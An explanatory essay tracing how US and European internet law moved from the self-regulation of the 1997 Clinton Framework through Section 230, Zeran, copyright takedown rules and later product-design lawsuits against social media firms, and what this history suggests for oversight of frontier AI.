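# What the history of internet self-regulation predicts for frontier AI oversight

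## What was the early-internet consensus against regulation?

In the mid-1990s, as the internet was turning from an academic network into a commercial one, the United States government, most of the young internet industry and many legal scholars agreed that companies and users should write most of its rules and that governments should intervene late and lightly, if at all. Over the next thirty years, courts, regulators and legislatures replaced much of this self-regulation with rules that carry penalties, quickly in some fields and very slowly in others.

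Both supporters and critics of light regulation now cite the episode in arguments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. In remarks on the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* page, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, praised Bill Clinton's "light touch" on the internet and warned against losing an AI race to China. He wants AI legislation to follow the mid-1990s pattern, according to *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, see the same years as a warning. They argue that Congress never wrote laws suited to search engines, social media, data brokers or cloud computing, and that AI companies now build on all of those markets.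 They call this backlog "regulatory debt," by analogy with the shortcuts that programmers take under deadline and have to fix later.

### Terms

Self-regulation means rules that an industry writes and enforces on itself, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Under co-regulation, industry drafts or applies the rules under a legal duty, and a public authority can step in. Marsden (2020), in *The Regulated End of Internet Law*, summarizes the legislator's message as "regulate or else" and gives the British example of a 2010 statute that put both the national domain-name registry and the industry body for on-demand television under co-regulation. Many arrangements fall between the two, and researchers graded them for the European Commission on a version of the Beaufort wind scale, in which higher scores mean more government involvement. Engineers setting technical standards among themselves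 score zero. Marsden calls some self-regulators "Potemkin" bodies because they have a website but few resources, no offices and little or no sign of enforcement.

Binding oversight means that a company has a legal duty, which a court or public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. The argument over AI is mostly about two forms of it, liability and licensing. Under liability, a court makes a company pay for harm after it has occurred. Licensing requires a company to get an authority's permission before doing something, such as releasing a model.

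### The 1997 Framework

The consensus got its official text on 1 July 1997, when Clinton released the White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It is a trade paper at heart, written when officials expected online commerce to reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, and it rests on five principles:

1. The private sector should lead, and governments should encourage self-regulation even where companies need to act together.
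2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions, which covers new and unnecessary rules, bureaucratic procedures and taxes on online trade.
3. Where government does have to act, it should aim for a predictable, minimal and simple legal environment that protects competition, intellectual property and privacy and prevents fraud.
4. Governments should recognise the internet's unusual qualities, above all its decentralised, bottom-up character, and should not assume that telephone and broadcasting law fits it.
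5. Online commerce should work on a global basis, under consistent law wherever buyer and seller live.

The White House argued that companies should be in charge because private firms had driven the internet's expansion, even though government money had helped to start it. It said that needless rules would reduce the supply of services and raise their prices, and that broadcasting law made little sense for a medium in which parents could install a filter. It also argued that the technology moved too fast for legislators, whose rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially rules that named a particular technology.

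The argument from speed is still in use. Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, made a version of it in GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates*, defending the current administration's advice that Congress wait to see how courts handle AI and copyright. The argument is good against technology-specific statutes but much weaker against general duties, such as the duty not to defraud, which do not depend on how a product works. The word "especially" in the 1997 text is a partial admission of this.

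Officials also wanted to act before other governments did. They listed taxes, limits on content, control of technical standards, rate regulation and licensing requirements among the measures that companies and users feared. They also warned that inconsistent local laws on compensation for harm could "substantially increase litigation", and the White House preferred to let the parties to a contract choose which liability rules applied to them. The 1997 paper therefore treated licensing and liability, the two remedies that people now propose for frontier AI, as hazards to commerce.

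The same paper also called for a good deal of law. Officials wanted stronger copyright treaties and legal recourse against piracy, and they considered government action against consumer fraud appropriate. They supported self-regulation on privacy, but wrote that if private efforts did not protect people effectively, "we will reevaluate this policy". They also wrote that children's data needed prompt attention, and that government might have to act if it did not receive it.

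The White House's *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), issued the same day, turned the principles into instructions for federal agencies. Clinton directed the Commerce Department and the White House budget office to encourage industry to adopt effective privacy codes within twelve months. Commerce was to do the same for content ratings and filtering software, and agencies were to report on progress every six months. Clinton set no penalty for companies that ignored the timetable. Cruz has spoken of an executive order that Clinton "signed into law". If he means this memorandum, he overstates its force, because it only guided agencies, gave companies no legal rights, and could be dropped by any later president.

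### Congress had other ideas

Washington as a whole did not share the Framework's position. Seventeen months before its release, Clinton had signed the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act banned indecent material online and also contained Section 230, under which courts do not treat online services as the publisher of what others post. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency ban on 26 June 1997, five days before Clinton presented his hands-off principles.

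That law provoked the best-known document of the period, *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. In it, Barlow (1996), a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." His covering email shows that he wrote it in protest at the Act, which had passed the Senate with only five votes against, though people often quote the text as if it described how things stood.

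For this reason, Marsden calls the idea of a hands-off United States a myth. Congress passed another child-protection statute in 1998 to restrict what people could see online, and the courts blocked that one too. He argues that the country's permissive regime for online content came about "by accident", through constitutional litigation. American restraint was therefore real in the executive branch and in commercial matters, but on speech it came mostly from judges.

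Marsden also finds that three views competed in 1997, though later accounts tend to describe only one. The internet's pioneers believed in collective self-regulation, in which responsible communities worked through consensus. Broadcasters, telephone companies and newspapers, which had businesses to protect, favoured ordinary state regulation. A smaller camp thought state regulation was inevitable once everybody was online, and wanted to make it responsive and respectful of human rights. Marsden says the self-regulatory view faltered in 2018, and he thinks co-regulation, which descends from the third view, has been replacing it. He advocates co-regulation, so his judgment of which view won deserves some caution, but his evidence that the views competed is solid.

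### Could the internet make its own law?

The scholarly case for self-rule is more careful than Barlow's. In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) observe that law normally follows territory and argue that the internet breaks this link in four ways.

"Law and Borders" (Johnson and Post, 1996) argues that the internet weakens four links between territory and law: power, effects, legitimacy and notice. States lose the power to control what crosses their borders, because there are too many messages to inspect and a determined user can make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Effects no longer cluster around a location either, since a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a website in Belgium does. The paper concludes that no territorial public has a better claim than any other to set the rules, and that the participants, who could be anywhere, have the strongest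 claim. Web users also lose the notice that a border post gives a traveller, because they have no idea which country's law might apply, whereas anyone who types a password into America Online knows that its terms of service govern there.

They also warn that if Minnesota may regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans can reach it, Singapore and Iraq may regulate American companies on the same grounds.

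Johnson and Post conclude that the law should treat cyberspace as a separate place, and that states should defer to its rules much as they defer to the internal rules of churches, clubs and stock exchanges. They answer "clearly no" to the question of whether Minnesota could prohibit a Ponzi scheme on a Cayman Islands website that Minnesotans use, and they expect the people who run online systems to police fraud themselves. But they think states should defer only where the online rules do not fundamentally impinge on the vital interests of people who never visit cyberspace.

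Goldsmith (1998) argues in *Against Cyberanarchy* that this proviso is often not met, because activity inside a network often harms people outside it. When someone uploads an author's book, defames a stranger, sells a fraudulent security or fixes prices by email, the victims never agreed to any terms of service. Private rule-making works well for default laws, which parties may vary by contract, but it cannot replace mandatory laws, which exist to protect third parties or to protect people from themselves.

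Goldsmith thinks the sceptics overrate the state's power when they picture every website answering to every country, because a country can generally enforce its law only against people who have a presence or assets on its soil, or whom it can extradite or pursue through a foreign court. He thinks they also underrate that power when they treat an offshore source as out of reach. In his hypothetical example, *Lady Chatterley's Lover* is criminal pornography in Singapore, and a Seattle bookseller sends it to a customer there. Singapore may never catch the seller, but it can still punish the buyer, require local access providers to screen traffic, or act against the local firms that process the payment. Some books will get through, but Goldsmith's test is whether the rule makes the activity difficult or expensive enough, and few laws anywhere achieve more.

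Goldsmith claimed only that states could legitimately regulate the internet, and expressly declined to say whether they should. Events soon supported that narrower claim. In 2000 a French case against Yahoo confirmed, according to Marsden, that American multinationals must obey national criminal law on hate speech. The theoretical dispute continued after the ruling, and Post (2002) replied directly to Goldsmith, but it had become hard to argue that states were powerless.

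Johnson, Post and Goldsmith had argued about whether governments would rule the internet. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig instead asked who would rule it if governments did not, and answered that software already did. His example was America Online, where members could address at most twenty-three people at once, while the company could write to everyone. Programmers rather than a legislature had set these rules, and no member could break them.

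The original internet's basic protocols were designed to carry data without regard to who sent it or what it contained, which protected speech and anonymity. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, pointed out that companies were already building identification and rating systems on top of those protocols with no government mandate. He cited RealJukebox, a music program that secretly examined users' hard disks and reported back to its maker until someone noticed. He concluded that "when government steps aside, it's not as if nothing takes its place." Still, he had little enthusiasm for government agencies. He thought it proper to let the market develop first, and wanted constitutional values to check its products as they check acts of Congress.

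In *What Larry Doesn't Get*, Post (2000) accepted nearly all of Lessig's description but rejected his remedy. His test case was a blacklist of internet providers that its managers believed helped senders of junk email. Other providers could subscribe to the list and delete all mail from the listed addresses. Lessig saw this as vigilantes making public policy, while Post saw activists taking part in a healthy process in which nobody had to obey and many competing rules could coexist. Post thought people would best protect their own values by choosing among those rules.

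This last exchange assumes that users can leave. Johnson and Post made the same assumption when they played down market power online so long as anyone could start a new service instantly. The assumption was reasonable for junk-mail filters in 2000, but it failed for search within a decade. Marsden cites the European Commission's finding that Google had held more than 90 per cent of the market in most European countries since at least 2008. The case for self-regulation weakens wherever a few firms dominate, as they do in frontier AI almost by definition.

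### Measuring how long oversight takes

Two intervals can be used to compare fields of internet law. Enactment lag is the time from the first official finding that voluntary measures fall short to the passage of a binding rule. The White House's 1997 remarks on privacy do not count as such a finding, because officials said only what they would do if self-regulation failed. Enforcement lag is the time from the passage of a binding rule to its first large penalty or order.

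The second interval is included because the date of a statute is weak evidence of whether anyone is overseeing anything. By statute date, binding American rules on online indecency began in February 1996, but the Supreme Court struck them down sixteen months later. European legislators passed a directive on electronic commerce in 2000, but the legal protection it offered access providers took effect only in January 2002.

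Enforcement can take far longer than that. The European Commission opened its investigation of Google's search business in November 2010 and fined the company a record €2.4 billion in June 2017, six years and seven months later. The rule it enforced, a ban on abusing a dominant market position, dates from the Treaty of Rome of 1957, so a list of new internet statutes would not have included it.

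## How did online intermediaries gain protection from lawsuits?

Congress acted quickly to protect online intermediaries from lawsuits, passing Section 230 in 1996, less than nine months after the court ruling that provoked it. Intermediaries are services that carry, host or rank material that other people supply. The provision's sponsors wanted to make self-regulation legally safe.

### Two New York rulings

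American defamation law had long distinguished publishers from distributors. A newspaper is responsible for everything it prints, including readers' letters, because its editors chose to print it. A bookshop is responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that something on its shelves was defamatory. In 1990 it was unclear whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop.

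Online intermediaries first won protection in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), a case in the Southern District of New York. CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 forums. One forum carried a daily newsletter, Rumorville, which allegedly called a competitor a "new start-up scam". CompuServe had no contract with the newsletter's publisher, because an outside firm ran the forum. CompuServe never saw issues before they went online, and it said it had received no complaints. The court treated CompuServe as a distributor and ruled in its favor without a trial. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that this protection would have ended as soon as somebody complained, so a service was safest when it knew as little as possible about what it carried.

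Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of a New York state trial court reached the opposite result for CompuServe's competitor. Prodigy had two million subscribers and advertised itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive language, and "board leaders" who could delete messages. When an unknown user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of "major criminal fraud", the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million, according to *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995). Prodigy argued that it could not read 60,000 messages a day, but Ain held that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had made it a publisher. Removing some offensive posts had thus exposed Prodigy to liability for all its users' posts, whereas CompuServe,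 which checked nothing, was liable for almost none.

Ain anticipated the objection that services would now stop moderating. He replied that customers who wanted a cleaner service would pay enough to cover the legal risk. This works for newspapers, whose editors can read every letter they print, but Prodigy would have been charging its customers for a risk it could hardly reduce by taking more care.

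The lawsuit was also a poor example to cite in favour of suing intermediaries. Stratton Oakmont is the firm depicted in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, and its president pleaded guilty to financial crimes in 1999. By then Prodigy had apologised and the firm had dropped its suit, according to press reports listed by the Digital Media Law Project.

### What Congress wrote

Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed their remedy in the House on 4 August 1995, ten weeks after Ain's ruling. In the Congressional Record (1995), Cox calls the ruling "backward" because it exposed to liability the companies best placed to keep pornography away from children. The Senate preferred a criminal ban on indecent material, but Cox and Wyden proposed that parents use filtering software instead. Wyden brought some to the chamber to show that it was already on sale.

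Another supporter, Joe Barton of Texas, said the amendment would help companies "self-regulate themselves without penalty of law", according to the Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995). No opponent claimed the ten minutes the chairman offered, so Wyden used them. The House approved the amendment 420 to 4, according to *The Regulated End of Internet Law*. Congress enacted both proposals, but the Supreme Court later struck down the ban, so online services kept their protection without the duty the ban had imposed.

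*Section 230 of the U.S. Communications Decency Act* protects any "provider or user of an interactive computer service", which includes access providers, websites, libraries and ordinary people who repost things. Courts may not treat any of them as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider", meaning anyone else responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A service that helps to write a defamatory post therefore has no protection for it. Cox (2020) describes the principle as holding creators liable and protecting platforms unless they are complicit in developing the illegal content.

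Congress attached no conditions to that protection, so a service keeps it even if it does not moderate or answer complaints. This differs from a safe harbour, which is legal protection that a company keeps only while it meets stated conditions.

Under a second paragraph, a service owes no damages for removing, voluntarily and in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It also owes no damages for supplying filtering tools. The first sentence would have defeated Stratton Oakmont's claim against Prodigy, and the second paragraph would have defeated a claim by a user whose post Prodigy had deleted.

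Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and states may enforce laws consistent with it. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

Between the House vote and the final Act, Congress dropped a clause that would have denied the federal communications regulator any authority over the internet. It also added a sentence that forbids any claim under a state or local law inconsistent with Section 230. This overriding of state law by federal law is called preemption. Because defamation is a matter of state law, the added sentence blocked the main way an injured person could sue.

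Kosseff (2023) argues in *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* that the law's purpose "is not static", because lawmakers' motives shifted between drafting, debate and enactment. In a report quoted in Goldman's *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, the committee that settled the final text named one specific aim, overruling the Prodigy decision. Graw Leary (2024) emphasises in testimony to Congress that legislators designed the wider Act to protect children. But Congress also included a policy in Section 230 of keeping the online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Protecting Prodigy served both goals, more moderation and less regulation, but the next important case was harder.

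### Zeran and the service that knew

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran called AOL that day. An employee promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction, and more advertisements appeared over the next few days while Zeran kept calling. By 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He received many death threats after an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the first post on air. He could not change his number because he used it for his business.

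Zeran sued AOL for reacting too slowly and for failing to screen out the later posts. He argued that Congress, by choosing the word "publisher", had abolished only the strict liability that Ain had imposed on Prodigy. On this reading, AOL was still a distributor, like a bookshop, and became liable once it knew about a defamatory post and left it up, which was in effect the standard of the CompuServe case.

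Wilkinson (1997) rejected this reading in *Zeran v. America Online*, writing for a unanimous federal appeals court. He reasoned that the law treats everyone who helps spread a defamatory statement as its publisher, so distributors are publishers whom courts judge by a more lenient standard. He added that a service that receives a complaint makes a publisher's decision when it chooses whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post.

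He also set out what would follow if a complaint were enough to create liability:

- AOL would have to investigate each complaint, form a legal opinion and decide on the spot, across a volume of posts that no print publisher faces.
- It would risk damages for leaving a post up and nothing for taking it down, so it would remove whatever anyone complained about, defamatory or not.
- Anybody who disliked a post could exploit this at no cost.
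- A service that went looking for bad posts would acquire knowledge of them, and therefore liability, so it would stop looking.

The weaker of the opinion's two arguments rests on the word "publisher." Legal treatises supported Wilkinson's reading, but Ain, whose ruling Congress meant to overrule, had used "publisher" to mean something separate from a distributor. *Zeran v. AOL*, an article FindLaw published in March 1998, already argued that the court had gone well beyond the statute and its history.

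His practical arguments are better, although the last one doesn't justify such broad protection. A court could have shielded a service from liability for what it learned through its own screening and still held it responsible for ignoring a victim's specific complaint. The risk that services will remove too much is harder to answer, and any system that relies on complaints has to deal with it.

The record does not settle what Congress intended. No speaker in the House debate said what should happen after a victim complained. Neither case Cox cited raised the issue, since CompuServe said it had received no complaint and Prodigy's liability did not depend on one. In October 1998, eleven months after Wilkinson's decision, Congress amended Section 230 to make services tell customers about parental-control software, but left the immunity unchanged. This is some evidence that legislators accepted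 the decision, but only weak evidence that they approved of it. Other courts followed Wilkinson, and the California Supreme Court's *Barrett v. Rosenthal* describes a broad immunity that courts have applied to publishers and distributors alike.

Wilkinson stressed that the person who wrote a defamatory message would still be accountable, but in this case that person never was. Zeran did not sue the author, and he blamed AOL for keeping too few records to identify one. AOL won on the written pleadings alone, so no court heard evidence about how quickly it had acted, though the two sides still disagreed about when it had removed the first post.

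### Two conditional designs

Because Section 230 excludes intellectual property, Congress had to write a separate rule for copyright. It did so in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Clinton signed on 28 October 1998. For a service that hosts users' files, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Before any dispute, the host registers an agent to receive complaints and adopts a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.
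2. A copyright owner sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and declares under penalty of perjury that he or she may act for the owner.
3. The host removes the file "expeditiously". No judge takes part, and Congress set no deadline in hours or days.
4. The host tells the user, who may send a counter-notice declaring under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The user must also accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
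5. The host forwards the counter-notice to the owner. It then restores the file after ten to fourteen business days, unless the owner reports having gone to court.

A host that follows these steps owes the copyright owner no damages for what its users stored. Even if no one sends a notice, it can lose this protection if it knows of an infringement and does nothing, or if it profits directly from infringement that it has the power to control. It has no general duty to search for pirated files. A host that ignores a notice has to defend itself under ordinary copyright law, but it is not automatically liable.

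European legislators chose a simpler test in the E-Commerce Directive of June 2000. A host was protected from liability as long as it did not actually know that it was storing something illegal. To be protected from damages claims, it also had to be unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it found out, it had to remove the material or block access promptly, or it lost its protection and national law decided whether it was liable. The legislators left notice and counter-notice procedures to member states. They also barred governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, although a court could still order a host to end or prevent a particular infringement.

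This test covered defamation, piracy and every other kind of illegal material, whereas American law treated complaints differently depending on the type of right involved. The table shows how the three regimes treat a defamatory post and a pirated song once the victim or copyright owner has sent the host a specific complaint.

| | Section 230 | US copyright takedown | EU E-Commerce Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
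| Defamatory post | The host may leave it up. The victim can sue only the author. | Does not apply. | The host now probably knows. It removes the post promptly or loses its protection. |
| Pirated song | Does not apply, because Congress excluded intellectual property. | The host removes the song, and restores it after a counter-notice unless the owner sues. | The same test applies as for the post. The user has no EU-wide right to a counter-notice. |

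Zeran would have done better in Europe, though perhaps not by much. His first telephone call would probably have given AOL the knowledge that obliged it to act promptly or lose its protection. But AOL would have had no general duty to watch for further advertisements, and most of his trouble came from the repeated postings.

The European rule also had the flaw that Wilkinson described, since a cautious host would delete a lawful post to be safe. The American copyright procedure at least gives the user a way to get the file back, but a user who objects has to risk a federal lawsuit.

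Scholars disagree somewhat about how much the two systems differed in practice. In *The Regulated End of Internet Law*, Marsden calls the European liability regime only modestly different from the American one. But he also cites Holznagel's finding that US courts protected internet providers that knew about unlawful content, had received notice of it, or had even paid for it. This is a large difference for someone in Zeran's position.

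### Why copyright owners did better

Copyright owners got a binding removal procedure two years and eight months after Section 230 became law, but people defamed or threatened by a post got no equivalent. Part of the reason may be that copyright complaints are easier to judge. A record company can show that it owns a song, while a host has no obvious way to find out whether a brokerage is run by criminals. But copyright has hard cases too, such as parody and quotation, and the counter-notice exists to deal with mistakes. European legislators applied the same test to both kinds of complaint.

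Bargaining power is a better explanation. The text that Cox brought to the House in August 1995 already contained the exception for intellectual property, so copyright owners never lost their right to sue. That November a federal court in California held, in a case against the access provider Netcom, that a provider could be liable if it knew of a user's infringement and failed to act. Online companies therefore needed protection that only Congress could give, while copyright owners wanted Congress to pass a law carrying out two international copyright treaties of December 1996. The 1998 Act gave each side part of what it wanted. The owners also had the White House's support, as the 1997 Framework had made clear.

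Once Wilkinson had ruled, defamation victims had nothing to offer online companies, which already had the protection they would have bargained for. Victims were also hard to organise, since few people expect to become the target of a hoax, and the only injured party anyone mentioned in the House debate was Stratton Oakmont. This account is an inference from the sequence of events, but it fits them better than the idea that Congress simply cared more about songs than reputations.

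### The case for the protection, and the reply

The Cato Institute makes an economic case for Section 230, citing a 2019 report by Engine, a group that supports start-ups. The report estimated that getting a suit dismissed at the outset usually costs $15,000 to $40,000. A case that goes further can cost hundreds of thousands, so a small forum may have to settle a claim it would have won. This is a strong argument for early dismissal, and it applies much more to small services than to large ones.

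Cato also cites a less useful comparison, from a study by Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt. In that study, 28 per cent of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8 per cent of digital music start-ups, which operated under the copyright rules. But music companies also had to buy licences from record labels, so the study cannot show how much of the gap came from liability.

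Brad Carson, who leads the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, set out two lines of criticism at a Senate hearing on the law's thirtieth anniversary (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). The first is that Congress needed only the paragraph on moderation, and judges could have worked out the rest case by case. The second is that the statute was defensible but the Zeran ruling was a mistake, which later courts made worse by extending immunity to product design and algorithmic promotion. Carson does not choose between them, and concedes that Zeran was "not an unreasonable decision" given how little guidance Congress had provided.

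The first view gives too little weight to the problem Cox and Wyden faced. The moderation paragraph protects a service from lawsuits by people whose posts it removes, but Stratton Oakmont sued over a post that Prodigy had left up. Congress therefore needed the sentence about publishers, or something like it, to reverse the result of that case. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, a report for Congress, judge that the First Amendment probably protects services less than Section 230 does, so the Constitution would not have been a full substitute.

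The second view is more persuasive, because Congress could have overruled the Prodigy decision and still required services to deal with specific complaints, much as it did for copyright in 1998. Carson also points out that dismissing these cases at the start saved legal fees but meant that courts never worked out what a reasonable service should do when somebody like Zeran calls.

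## How did lawsuits get past that protection?

After *Zeran*, lawyers for injured users looked for claims that Section 230 did not cover. The provision applies only when a claim treats a service as the publisher of information that came from somebody else, so a plaintiff can argue that the service helped create the material or that the claim has nothing to do with publishing. Both arguments have worked in some courts. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay American states up to $17.1 billion in a case that relied partly on the second argument.

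### Roommates.com and the sex-trafficking exception

Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who needed them. To use the site, people had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and say what they would accept in a roommate. Fair-housing groups sued for discrimination. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that Section 230 protected the site for whatever users typed into an open comments box, but not for questions it had written and answers it had required.

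The Ninth Circuit restated the test in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). A site loses protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct", but offering "neutral tools" is not enough to lose it. The rule has helped few plaintiffs, because most services let users write what they like in a blank box. Roommates.com itself won in 2012, when the same court decided that housing law does not govern the choice of a flatmate.

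Congress made the next change. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston held that Section 230 barred women from suing Backpage, a classified-advertising site, over listings that traffickers had used to sell them when they were minors. Senate investigators reported in January 2017 that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words that pointed to child trafficking. In April 2018 Donald Trump signed FOSTA, which created an exception to Section 230. The House had passed it by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, with Ron Wyden, Section 230's co-author, voting against it.

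Under FOSTA, Section 230 no longer stops victims from bringing federal civil suits over sex trafficking or states from prosecuting it, as judges noted in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026). Congress also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution, but prosecutors have seldom used that charge. Federal agents had seized Backpage five days before Trump signed the law, which they could do because Section 230 had never limited federal criminal law.

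### How a design claim works

A design claim blames harm on how a company built its product rather than on the content it carried. *Lemmon v. Snap* is the leading example. Snapchat had a filter that printed a user's speed on a photo or video. Three young men in Wisconsin died in 2017 when their car hit a tree, shortly after one of them used the filter at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents of two of them sued, alleging that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100.

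In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the case proceed. The parents relied on every manufacturer's duty to make a reasonably safe product, which Snap could have met by removing the filter. The danger came from the driving, so it would have been the same if nobody had seen the picture.

The same reasoning applies to autoplay, the feature that starts another video when one ends:

1. The plaintiff names a feature that the company built.
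2. The plaintiff relies on an ordinary duty to design products with reasonable care, or to warn of dangers the company knows about.
3. The plaintiff shows that the company could have met the duty without reading, removing or changing anyone's post. A company can switch off autoplay for children without knowing what the videos contain.
4. The plaintiff traces the injury to the feature. Lost sleep or compulsive use will do, but an injury caused by what one video told viewers to do will not.

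Section 230 blocks a claim if the alleged duty would make the company monitor users' posts, even if the claim is called "product liability." A minor who sued the dating app Grindr for matching him with adult men lost in 2025 for this reason. The Ninth Circuit treated matching as a way of passing on other people's information, and thought Grindr could not keep adults and children apart without monitoring what users supplied.

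### The harder case of recommendations

A recommendation algorithm is a feature the company built, but it works by choosing among other people's posts. The Supreme Court could have settled how Section 230 applies to these algorithms in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The justices declined to rule on Section 230 because they had just rejected a very similar claim against Twitter under the anti-terrorism law and thought the family's complaint had little chance whether or not Section 230 applied.

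A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted content moderation. It said that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their own standards to select and order posts. This helped the platforms under the First Amendment, but plaintiffs soon used it against them, arguing that if a feed is the platform's own expression, it is not information from somebody else.

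The federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted that argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* in August 2024. A ten-year-old girl had died trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves, after TikTok recommended videos of it to her. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims, because the recommendations were TikTok's own speech.

*Anderson* goes further than *Lemmon*, and its reasoning is weaker. The girl's injury depended entirely on what the videos showed, so a pure design claim would have been hard to win. The Supreme Court had also expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to how users behave. And if choosing and arranging posts is always the platform's own speech, leaving up a defamatory post would seem to be too, yet Congress wrote Section 230 to remove liability for doing that.

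On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled the other way in a case about Myanmar. Two Rohingya women sought at least $150 billion from Meta, alleging that Facebook's 2009 algorithm had a design defect: it promoted hateful posts because they drew more reactions, and so fuelled the violence that drove the women from their homes. The court said that the violence came from what the posts said, and that under its precedents recommending posts is part of publishing them. The women also complained that Burmese speakers could report posts only in English. That claim might have had a better chance after a 2025 ruling on Twitter's reporting tools, but their lawyers barely argued it.

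All three judges said their court had read Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would follow *Anderson* and protect decisions to publish, withdraw or alter a post, but not decisions to promote one. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta was opposing their request in June, according to *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026).

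### Two verdicts in two days

The first design claim over social media addiction to reach a jury came from a woman the Los Angeles court identified as K.G.M. She said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. She sued in 2023, and TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. She was 20 at the time of the verdict.

Meta tried to stop the case by arguing that her real complaint was about content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected that argument on 5 November 2025 in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Christina Arlington Smith v. TikTok Inc* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025), the ruling cleared the way for the first of thousands of such cases to go before juries.

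At the five-week trial, K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they said led people to use the apps longer and less intentionally. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), one of YouTube's main defences was that it is a video service, not social media. Lawyers for both companies also repeatedly asked whether the evidence had moved into users' content, which Section 230 protects.

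On 25 March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor, though not necessarily the only one, in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended $3 million more as punishment. Kuhl refused a new trial in early June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

Meta and Google can easily afford $6 million, but more than 3,300 similar suits were pending in California's state courts and about 2,400 in federal court, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). At $6 million each, the state cases alone would cost about $20 billion. One verdict is a poor guide to the average, but both sides can use it as a starting point in settlement talks.

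The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state's attorney general had accused the company of enabling child sexual exploitation and of misleading people about how safe its services were. Section 230 is less of an obstacle to the claim that Meta misled people than to a design claim, because a company's statements about its own safety are not someone else's information.

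### The states' case against Meta

In the largest case, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram in November 2021 and sued Meta in October 2023, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Their one design claim was that Meta designed its apps to encourage compulsive use. They also accused Meta of deceiving the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

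Meta argued that Section 230 spared it from standing trial, and appealed as soon as the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let most of the claims proceed. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit, so a company that loses the argument early must normally wait until the case is over to appeal. The judges did not decide which features Section 230 protects, and noted that Gonzalez Rogers had already found Section 230 to be "a fairly significant limitation" on the states' claims.

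This procedural ruling matters because much of Section 230's value lies in early dismissal. A company can still get a case dismissed at the outset, but if it fails, it may have to hand over internal documents and have its executives testify, even if an appeals court would later decide that Section 230 had protected it all along.

The trial opened in Oakland eight days later. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company publicly acknowledged, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a reminder to close the app. They said he had promoted it publicly although few teenagers used it.

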